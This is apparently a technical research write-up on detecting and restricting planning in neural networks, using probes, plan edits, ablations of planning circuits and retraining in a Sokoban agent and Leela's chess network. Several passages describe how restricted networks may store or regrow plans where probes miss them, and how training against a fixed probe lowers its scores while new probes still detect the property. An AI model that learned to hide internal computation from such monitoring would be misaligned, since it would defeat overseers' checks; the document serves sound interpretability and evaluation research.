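A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would keep track of two facts about each square. "Agent Approach Direction" is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. "Box Push Direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels come from the agent's moves in the rest of the game, so they describe what this agent will do, including its mistakes.

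Each layer of the agent's memory holds 32 numbers per square. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of one square's 32 numbers for each of the five labels. With only 160 weights, it is too small to work out a route, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already worked out most of the route. A larger version uses the numbers from a patch of three by three squares. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same probes on the raw board description.

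Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives all five labels equal weight. The score for a label is high only if the probe finds most squares with that label and raises few false alarms. The following averages, calculated from their scores for the individual labels, are for the second layer:

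| What the probe sees | Agent Approach Direction | Box Push Direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the agent's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Nine squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Nine squares of the agent's memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The agent's memory at a single square is enough to predict most future box pushes at that square. Including the memory at neighboring squares improves the predictions little, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

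But the raw board is a rather weak baseline, because a probe on one raw square gets only the contents of that square. A network of heuristics could compute more useful features, such as "box next to a free target", which would help a probe predict the next pushes even if the network never looked ahead. A restricted agent might therefore beat this baseline without planning, so the experimenter also needs to measure how a probe scores on a network that certainly doesn't plan.

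If the probe fails, that shows only that it could not find this information, in this form, in this part of the network, which may still store a plan in some other way. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list, with one action for each of the next ten time steps. Probes with 10,240 weights, which took an entire layer as input, did only slightly better on the agent's memory than on the raw board. A researcher who had tried only these probes might have concluded that the agent does not plan. In a small version of Pac-Man, Bush and colleagues found little sign that another DRC agent represented its approach directions for the rest of the game. After some experimentation, however, they could predict which squares it would cross in the next 16 steps.

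### Watching plans form and change

Being able to read a network's future moves is evidence of look-ahead, but internal planning also requires the network to evaluate where those moves lead. To look for this evaluation, Bush and colleagues applied the probes after each run through the agent's layers and drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board. Lines of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met.

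Some of these plans changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to a nearby target. This was the shortest route, but the push would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. The arrows then changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows formed a detour. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not others.

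Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. The predictions grew more accurate over those runs, as one would expect if the agent were refining a plan.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead, since the researchers who interpret the revisions as a search that evaluates routes rely mostly on selected examples from levels they built by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan in their own DRC agent and couldn't find one. The number of extra steps a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. But an agent may be able to reject an impossible route without scoring it, for instance because a wall blocks the square it would have to push from.

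A network may still evaluate plans even if an experimenter sees no revisions, because the evaluation could happen between two probe readings or in a part of the network that the probes do not cover. If probes can read a restricted agent's future moves, the agent should therefore count as a possible planner even if its plans never seem to change.

### Rewriting the plan

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan to see whether the agent's behavior followed. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each label $k$. If $g_{x,y}$ is the agent's memory at square $(x,y)$, then the edit

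$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

pushes the memory toward representing label $k$ at that square.

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally chose the short way. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" along the short way. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way until the agent had set off along it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a baseline, they used random weights of similar overall size.

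| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

They also used edits to improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the most obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later, and it solved none of them without extra thinking time. Some edits that marked the corridor entrance as part of its path, or steered it to push the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. General damage to the network is unlikely to improve its play in this way.

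Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits under harder conditions, using 24,000 data points from standard hard levels and changing the memory only at the current square of the agent, box or target. When they edited the predicted direction of a box, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Edits to the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, although the probe predicted that direction with an F1 score of 0.72. The box that the agent would push next was similarly easy to predict, but editing it worked in only 5.5% of cases.

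The 7.1% is far below the success rates above 90% in Bush and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments used different levels and different edits. Bush and colleagues also marked every square of the short path as "never", and without this step the success rate for the agent's path fell considerably. Editing a single square leaves the rest of the plan in place, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the contradiction between the edit and the remaining plan disrupts the network. They also found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing.

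If a network's behavior doesn't follow an edit to its plan, the network may not use the plan, or the edit may have been too small, too large or in the wrong place. The right size varies between networks. For a DRC agent with nine layers run once per action, Bush and colleagues had to multiply the weights by four. A failed edit is evidence against planning only if the same method, tuned with the same effort, works on a comparable network that does plan.

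### Extra thinking time

The thinking-time test, in which Taufeeque and colleagues found their 4.7% gain, doesn't require access to the activations. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of their behavioral findings, reports that the gain levels off after six steps.

Bush and colleagues studied when this benefit appears in training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved only when given five extra steps to think. Copies benefited reliably only once their representations of future moves were well developed. The copies that solved more levels with extra time were also those whose plans became more accurate during that time. This makes it less likely that the benefit and the representations appeared together by chance,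 which could easily happen because many abilities improve early in training.

They also built levels that test more specifically for planning. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The longer the corridor, the further the agent has to look ahead to see the problem. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three to do so when it was 14 squares long. If the agent merely needed a few steps to get its memory going, the length of the corridor should make little difference.

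The DRC agent sometimes gains planning time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the agent's plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51% against 68%), and it improved about 60% faster per step during the cycle. When the researchers made the agent wait for as many steps as its upcoming cycle would have taken, 82.39% of the cycles disappeared. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these agents replaced much of their circling with standing still.

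Pacing makes it harder to interpret a thinking-time test that shows no gain, because an agent that already takes extra time when it needs to has less to gain from a forced wait. A purely feedforward network cannot gain at all, because it has no memory between steps and computes the same output each time it sees the same board. Yet Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers forms a plan across its layers, and editing that plan changed its behavior.

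Even a network with memory can gain very little from extra thinking steps. A DRC agent with one layer run nine times per action solved only 0.8% more medium levels with five thinking steps, although edits to its plan could steer it. If the extra steps change the outcome on 10% of 1,000 levels, the standard error of the gain is about one percentage point, so a gain of 0.8 points could be chance. A clear gain would not prove that the network plans, since extra steps might also help a network of heuristics spread information across the board.

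### Forgotten puzzles

A restricted agent may still be planning even if it plays as badly as expected of an agent that cannot plan. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's policy network often computes the right move and then plays a different one. They used a method called the logit lens, which shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. They took the activations after each layer, switched off everything that later layers would have added, and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. In some puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output did not.

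They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for positions that are hard to solve without look-ahead. They also required that the network find the rest of the solution when given the correct first move. For comparison, the network solved 23,601 positions that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

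Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. They wanted to check whether look-ahead might have failed on these puzzles, with the middle layers finding the winning move by luck or by heuristics. Probes predicted the player's next move after the winning one with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers also selected forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was clearly active and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting a single connection that carries information from the later move to the first one displaced the winning move in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the others, the information may have taken another path, or heuristics may have supported the same move.

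The later layers gave increasing weight to safety, such as protecting the network's own king and limiting the opponent's threats. To test whether this caused the network to drop the solutions, the researchers changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Still, together with the tests for look-ahead, this is good evidence that a preference for safe moves often overrides a correct solution.

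Poor play doesn't prove that a network has stopped planning, because a restriction might leave the plan intact and only weaken its influence on the output. The measured capability loss would then be too large, since the network would still use computation on a plan that has little effect, while a network that didn't plan could use that computation for better heuristics. Later training could also reconnect the plan to the output.

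### Requirements for a sound check

The check should begin after all training has ended and the weights are fixed. The experimenter should then record new games and train new probes on them. Bush and colleagues retrained their probes for each copy of the agent because the labels depend on how the agent plays. A network whose planning has been restricted may also store the same plan in a different combination of activations, where an old probe would miss it. New probes should cover every layer and, in a recurrent network, every run through the layers.

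Some of these probes should be nonlinear. Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent represents plans linearly, so that weighted sums of activations are enough to read them, but they note that this assumption may be too restrictive for other agents. However, the activations may contain the whole board, so a large enough nonlinear probe could work out the solution by itself. The experimenter should therefore train probes of several sizes and compare their scores with those of identical probes trained on the raw board and on a network with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues made the random-weights comparison and found that these probes also did worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones, so some of the drop in accuracy from 90% to 79% may come from the positions themselves.

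Any probe, set of levels or type of edit used to train or select the restricted network cannot also be used to test it, because training may have removed only what that test detects. This applies especially to probes used as training penalties. The experimenter should set some tests aside from the beginning and use them only once. Sandmann and colleagues took a similar precaution with the ordinary puzzles by choosing the strength of their steering on one half and measuring its effect on the other.

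The check also needs a *positive control*, a network known to plan, in which every test must detect planning. The best choice is an unrestricted agent with the same architecture and training budget. A second planning network that stores its plans differently is also useful, such as a feedforward agent if the restricted one is recurrent. The check also needs a network that certainly does not plan, such as one with too few layers to trace a route across the board. If the tests detect planning in that network, they are measuring something else.

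Finally, the experimenter should state the check's detection limit, the smallest amount of planning it would detect. One way to estimate this is to take a random fraction $q$ of levels, replace the non-planning agent's activations and moves on them with those of the planning agent used as the positive control, and run the complete check. The experimenter repeats this many times at each of several values of $q$. The detection limit is the smallest $q$ at which the check finds planning in, say, 95% of repetitions.

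This limit also bounds how much undetected planning could distort the measured gap. If such planning affects at most a fraction $q$ of levels, and raises the chance of solving each by at most $\Delta$ percentage points, then it adds at most $q\Delta$ to the restricted agent's score. For example, if $q$ is 10% and $\Delta$ is 60 points, undetected planning could add up to 6 points, so the 4-point gap from the beginning would be compatible with a true loss of 10 points. To keep this error below one point, the check would have to be sensitive enough to detect planning that affects fewer than 2% of levels.

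Existing tests may be much less precise than that. When Bush and colleagues edited the agent's path in the third layer, the success rates for five sets of random weights had a standard deviation of 38 points. The standard error of this baseline is therefore about 17 points, so an edit that raised success by 30 points might not stand out. Testing many more sets of random weights would be an easy way to reduce this noise.

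Dilution across levels covers planning that happens only occasionally. But a restricted agent might plan on every level, either only a step or two ahead or with poorly formed plans. To find the detection limit for those cases, the experimenter can run the same tests on copies of the positive control saved early in training, when its plans are still developing, and on levels that require different depths of look-ahead. Each limit holds only for planning that resembles the control's, because every test might miss plans that a network stores differently.

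## What does deleting an identified planning circuit measure?

The most direct way to stop a trained network from planning is to find its planning *circuit*, the group of parts that together do the planning, and switch it off, which is called *ablation*. The resulting drop in performance measures the network's reliance on the circuit, and may be much larger than the capability a network loses by being unable to plan. For example, when researchers wiped the plan from a Sokoban agent's memory before every move, the agent's solve rate fell by more than half.

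### From finding the circuit to scoring the network

An experimenter first needs to know which parts to delete. They can use probes to find candidates and *activation patching* to test whether the candidates affect the output. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one important detail, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the first run continue. If the output changes a lot, the activation carried information about that detail.

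Once patching has narrowed down the circuit, the experimenter replaces its activations with values that contain no plan, leaves the weights unchanged, and scores the network on tasks that were not used to find the circuit. As a control, the experimenter also makes an equally large deletion elsewhere in the network, since any deletion of that size may do some damage.

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same part of a network, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model. Suppose a network plays a knight sacrifice if the move's total score is above zero. Heuristics contribute −0.2 and two copies of the plan contribute 0.6 each, so the total is 1.0. If the experimenter deletes one copy, the total drops to 0.4 and the network still plays the move. If the experimenter instead replaces that copy's contribution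 with −0.6, patched in from a position where the sacrifice fails, the total drops to −0.2 and the network plays something else. Each copy therefore appears important under patching but dispensable under ablation, which stops the sacrifice only if both copies are deleted together.

### What should replace the deleted activations?

A component might output 4 if the rook's path to h4 is clear and 6 if something blocks it, each in half of all positions. To remove this information, an experimenter has to replace the output with some other number. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compared several replacement methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The last column below gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each method, for the median component.

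| Ablation | Replacement | In the example | Optimal loss as a share of this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 0, far from both normal values | 11.1% |
| Mean | the average over many inputs | 5, near both normal values | 33.0% |
| Resampled | the value from another input, picked at random | 4 or 6, wrong half of the time | 17.7% |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | whichever number works best | 100% |

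All four methods delete the information about the current position. They can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call "spoofing". A resampled 6 makes later layers treat a clear path as blocked, and a 0 may push them into a state that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation keeps this second effect as small as possible. If $M(x)$ is the intact network's output for input $x$, $M(x;a)$ its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how much the two differ, the replacement is

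$$a^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,min}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big).$$

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Any loss beyond what the best constant causes therefore comes from the choice of replacement. By this measure, zero ablation overstated the importance of the median component about ninefold, though the ratios may be quite different for a planning circuit.

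Zero ablation is especially harsh in transformers because all components write to a shared set of activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones. In its experiments, preserving performance required keeping more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to averages.

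Optimal ablation is the best of the four methods for a planning circuit, provided that the experimenter fits the constants on levels outside the test set. The constants may amount to a fixed default such as "push right", but this is acceptable because the default is a heuristic, and a network without planning can still use heuristics.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions in which Leela's policy network was likely to look ahead. They gave 900,000 Lichess puzzles to a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters and discarded any puzzle in which it assigned more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela assigned at least 50% to each of those moves and the weak network assigned at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was close to forced. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%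 of the original set.

Patching requires a second version of each position. A program tried small changes, such as adding a pawn, and picked one that ruined the best move for Leela but hardly affected the weak network's output. Simple heuristics would therefore mostly fail to distinguish the two versions. The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the correct move's *log odds*, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

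In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, patching the altered square had the largest effect in early layers. The largest effect in the middle layers was at h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn, and in the last layers it was at g6, where the knight lands now. The pattern held across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the square where the player will land on their next turn lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and both landing squares, the strongest of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

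The researchers also deleted single connections. An attention head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information passes from one square to the other. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the later move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

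This contrast depends on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. This happens in only 47% of the original puzzles. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, zeroing the 4,095 other weights had the larger effect.

Jenner and colleagues also targeted the evaluation of the later move. They found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the player's second move, they blocked information from leaving the square where that move lands through the heads for the piece that moved there. In the example, this should keep the network from noticing that a rook on h4 gives mate. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the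 best evidence in the study that the network evaluates the position it looks ahead to, as internal planning requires.

A probe identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The three lines of evidence make a strong case that Leela's network looks ahead in these positions. They don't measure how much playing strength the network loses after the deletion, because a fall of 1.88 in log odds cuts the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%, but from 99% only to 94%. In the second case the network still plays the right move. To measure reliance, an experimenter would have to count the puzzles the network fails or the games it loses afterward.

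### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth move (counting both players' moves) affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the landing square of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe predicted that square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

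Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. It mattered even more if the line ends in checkmate. In some longer puzzles without checkmate, another head in the same layer had a larger role. In two types of three-move puzzle, no single head had a strong effect when patched. The head that stands out in an average over all puzzles is therefore only part of the circuit.

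To find out whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves at least 30% probability each. Patching the landing square of the later move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This is good evidence that both lines influence the output, but weaker evidence that the network compares them. Probabilities sum to 1, so anything that weakens one line tends to strengthen the other. Cruz also found that the layer-12 head carried information within each line but not between them, and cautioned that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

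### Wiping the Sokoban agent's plan

The DRC agent's memory is easier to separate into parts. It consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square of the puzzle. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* classifies every channel by manual inspection. In 59 of them, which it calls path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. The other 37 represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

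For the ablation, the researchers set the chosen channels' stored values to zero, then recomputed them from the previous observation alone. This removes what the channels accumulated over earlier steps but keeps the values closer to normal than leaving them at zero would. The researchers tested the agent on medium-difficulty levels.

| Channels wiped | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
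| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

These are almost certainly relative losses, not percentage points. The paper describes them as percentage drops compared with the original network, and reports a 100% drop for another ablation after which the agent solved no levels. A drop of 100 percentage points would require the intact agent to solve every level, which it doesn't, because extra thinking time still improves its success rate. If the intact agent solved 75% of levels, a relative drop of 57.6% would lower its success rate by 43 percentage points, to 32%.

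The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, since both involve 37 channels. Wiping path channels did about four times as much damage, which is strong evidence that the agent depends on the plan it carries from step to step.

But the agent can still plan within a step. The wipe doesn't affect the nine layers of computation the agent runs for each action, and each layer can extend a plan by one square at both ends. On a board with 8 by 8 playable squares, the agent may be able to rebuild a short plan before every move. Some of the levels it still solves may depend on these plans, so the table may understate its total reliance on planning.

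The low figure for the other 37 channels also needs careful interpretation. They include eight channels that turn the plan into the next action. When the researchers edited four of these to select a different action, the agent took that action 99.7% of the time. Wiping the memory of such channels probably does little harm because the agent recomputes its next action at every step. The ablation measures the value of what a channel remembers, so it can give a low figure for a channel that is essential in other ways.

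The same paper describes how the agent builds its plan, which suggests a more thorough deletion. Small groups of weights extend a path from one square to the next. When the path reaches a wall, a negative value forms and travels back along it, erasing the last steps and letting another route develop. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between them, both routes stayed active.

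This is more of a comparison between plans than the earlier study of the agent found, although the stronger route is not always the better one. In one level, two partial routes each needed two more squares to reach the target. The agent completed both but took the one of length 13 instead of the one of length 7. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on the work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the mechanism "sort of a value function". Deleting the weights that extend paths would stop the agent from using this mechanism to rebuild its plans within a step.

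### Why these losses are not capability costs

Every weight in the DRC agent was trained alongside a working plan. The parts that choose the next action learned to read the path channels, and better heuristics would have earned little extra reward in situations that the plan already handled. After the deletion, the agent still has the weights trained for planning, but it no longer has a stored plan.

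The measured loss shrinks as the experimenter lets more of the network adapt. Let $P(\theta)$ be the intact network's score and $P(\theta,a)$ its score with the circuit's activations held at the constants $a$. Then

$$P(\theta)-P(\theta,0)\ \ge\ P(\theta)-\max_{a}P(\theta,a)\ \ge\ P(\theta)-\max_{\theta',\,a}P(\theta',a).$$

The first loss comes from zero ablation. The second uses the constants that give the best score, which is close to Li and Janson's method. The third is the loss that remains after ideal retraining of all the other weights with the circuit still switched off. Even the third does not measure the capability a network loses when it cannot plan, because the retrained network may have learned to plan in other parts.

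The gap between the first and third losses can be large. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) gives an example from a small network of simulated spiking neurons. With one random seed, the network reached 99.5% accuracy when it trained without a special group of neurons from the start, but ended at 53.0% when the researchers removed the same group five epochs (passes through the training data) into training. The network had come to depend on neurons it could have done without. With most seeds, the network tolerated the removal, and the task did not involve planning.

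### What can distort the loss?

Ablation can add to the loss by creating abnormal values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from those a network normally produces, which may be harmless or may change how the network behaves. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes attempts to detect the harmful cases. Leela's single attention weight is fairly safe to ablate, because weights near zero are common. In Sokoban, the wiped channels hold fresh values while the others still contain traces of the old plan, a mixture the agent never encountered in training. Repeating the test with resampled values and optimal constants would show how much of the 57.6% comes from abnormal values.

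Planning circuits may also do other work. Jenner and colleagues suspect that the heads that follow piece movements serve many simpler functions, such as identifying which pieces are currently under attack. Damage to those functions could explain some of the large losses seen on 60% of puzzles, although the small effect of blocking a random square makes this less likely. In the extreme case, researchers replaced the DRC agent's entire hidden state with average values at the start of every step. The agent solved no levels, but this result can't separate the loss of planning from other damage. Sokoban levels with one box beside its target and a clear push could serve as the reflex task for detecting such damage.

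We can attribute the 31-point difference between the 41.3% and the 10.5% to planning only if wiping path channels does the same collateral damage as wiping the others. We can't assume this, because the two groups of channels have different functions.

Deleting an incomplete circuit can understate the loss, because the parts that survive may go on planning. Wiping 37 random path channels, 63% of the total, caused 72% of the full loss. If the channels were backups for one another, wiping that many should have caused a much smaller loss. The 21 channels that the researchers could not interpret could still hold other copies of the plan. In Leela's network, cutting one connection had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, and Cruz's results suggest that other heads do similar work. An experimenter can add suspected parts to the deletion one group at a time until the loss stops growing,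 but each addition risks more collateral damage.

Networks can also compensate for a deletion without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught them to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of several sizes and families also partly compensate when single attention heads are ablated.

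Such compensation distorts the result if the later layers use a second copy of the plan, because the network is then still planning. If they fall back on heuristics instead, the network recovers performance without planning, and that performance should count in the result. The experimenter can tell which is happening by training new probes on the damaged network and repeating the edits to its plan.

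The choice of puzzles also affects the result. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, and on such a set a deletion can only turn successes into failures. Suppose a network solves 80% of all puzzles, and a deletion makes it fail 30% of those but solve 10% of the rest. The loss is 30 percentage points on the solved puzzles and 22 overall. A deletion could repair some of Leela's failures, since in the forgotten puzzles its late layers override a correct solution. The solved puzzles are suitable for locating the circuit, but the experimenter should measure the loss on a new set that includes failures. The Sokoban figures don't have this problem because they cover both levels the agent had solved and levels it hadn't.

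### Delete, retrain and test for regrowth

To better estimate the capability a network loses when it cannot plan, the experimenter has to delete the circuit, hold it at fixed values, retrain the other weights for a stated number of steps, and run the full check for planning on the retrained network. Two comparison networks should get the same additional training. One is the intact network, because more training may improve any network. The other is missing a random part of the same size but can still rebuild its plan, so it shows the effect of the smaller size.

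A brief literature search found no one who has done this with a planning circuit. The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained models to recognize names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models. The table gives the overall F1 scores for one of them, DistilBERT.

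| Stage | F1 |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 |

Reliance on the pruned neurons was 0.903, about a hundred times the 0.009 that was still missing after eight epochs. The ablation alone would have made these neurons look indispensable. But the 0.009 doesn't measure how much the model loses without the concept of a place either, because the model had learned the concept again, mostly in earlier layers and often in neurons that had responded to similar concepts before. If a planning circuit regrew in the same way, a nearly complete recovery would be no evidence of how well a network can do without planning.

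As a control, half of the neurons in another model, DistilGPT2, were pruned at random. This lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than pruning the place-name neurons caused. A large loss after deleting half of a network is therefore poor evidence that the deleted half was special. After eight epochs of retraining, the randomly pruned model reached 0.453, slightly above its score before pruning, so the intact network needs the additional training as well.

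Circuits can return in almost their old form. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers trained a language model on corrupted data until it lost a simple skill, completing a span of years with an end year later than the start year. After three epochs on clean data, the model had regained the skill, and individual attention heads had resumed their original roles. A deletion experiment would hold those heads at fixed values, but the researchers did not, so the old circuit could re-form in place.

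The retraining budget has to specify which weights may change. In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026), researchers removed one pathway from a recurrent network and then retrained only the output layer. On a parity task, accuracy stayed near chance for most input lengths. Because the rest of the network could not adapt, this experiment can't show whether a fully retrained network could have learned the task without the pathway.

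Deciding how long to retrain is harder. Heuristics that could replace a plan may take many steps to learn, so a short retraining run overstates the loss, but a long run gives planning time to return. In the DRC agent's original training, the mechanism by which one direction suppresses another was in place after 19 million of 2 billion steps, or less than 1%. Four other agents trained from different random weights developed similar path channels. A new planner may therefore form in the remaining channels within even a few percent of the original steps. The experimenter should save copies of the network throughout retraining and test each one for planning.

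The size of the Sokoban circuit also makes it hard to choose a control. Only 37 channels lie outside the circuit, so deleting 59 channels at random always removes at least 22 path channels. A test straight after deletion must therefore compare deleting 37 path channels with deleting the 37 channels outside the circuit, as the researchers did. After retraining, a random deletion of 59 is a fair control, because both networks have 37 channels left and differ only in their starting points for retraining.

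Suppose an agent solves 90% of levels when intact and 30% after its planning circuit is deleted. After retraining, it solves 85%, compared with 88% for the randomly damaged agent and 91% for the intact one. If the check finds no planning in the agent with the deleted circuit, and 91% is the best that any unrestricted agent achieves at this budget, the capability loss is at most 6 percentage points. The randomly damaged agent also falls 3 points short of the intact one, so half of the loss may come from having a smaller network. If the check does find planning, the 85% includes the benefit of relearned planning, and the true loss could be well above 6 points. The experimenter can delete the new circuit and retrain again, but as long as training rewards only solved levels, it does not discourage the agent from learning to plan a third time.

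## What happens when training penalizes look-ahead representations?

To discourage a network from planning, an experimenter can add a penalty on representing future steps to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda D.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ is the *decodability* of future steps (how well a probe can read them from the activations), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $D$ relative to the task loss. If the penalty applies from the start of training, the network has the whole run to develop heuristics.

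One way to define $D$ is as a probe's improvement over guessing. If $z$ is a future step, $h$ the activations and $p(z\mid h)$ the probability that the probe gives to the correct step, then

$$D=\ell_0-\ell,\qquad \ell=-\mathbb{E}\,\log p(z\mid h),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the loss of the best guess that ignores the activations. Suppose the agent's next box push is left or right equally often. Then $\ell_0$ is about 0.7 nats, and a probe that gives the correct direction 90% has a loss of about 0.1, so $D$ is about 0.6.

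The experiments described below penalized or erased properties other than look-ahead, such as gender, race, word class and toxicity. They show what these methods remove and damage, but not how much an agent would lose without look-ahead.

### Penalizing with a fixed probe

The simplest method is to train a probe on a finished network, freeze the probe and use its output as the penalty while the network trains further. Wehner and Fritz (2025) did this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on toxic online comments. Their probe estimated the probability of toxicity from the activations in layer 20, and they added $\lambda$ times this probability to the loss.

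Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. Each figure comes from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the three-reply difference could easily be chance.

The probe scores are more informative. Wehner and Fritz report AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic reply higher than a random harmless one. The probe used as the penalty had an AUC of 0.942 after penalized training, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. But new probes reached 0.973, so probes could still detect toxicity easily. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the original probe's scores but left their order mostly unchanged.

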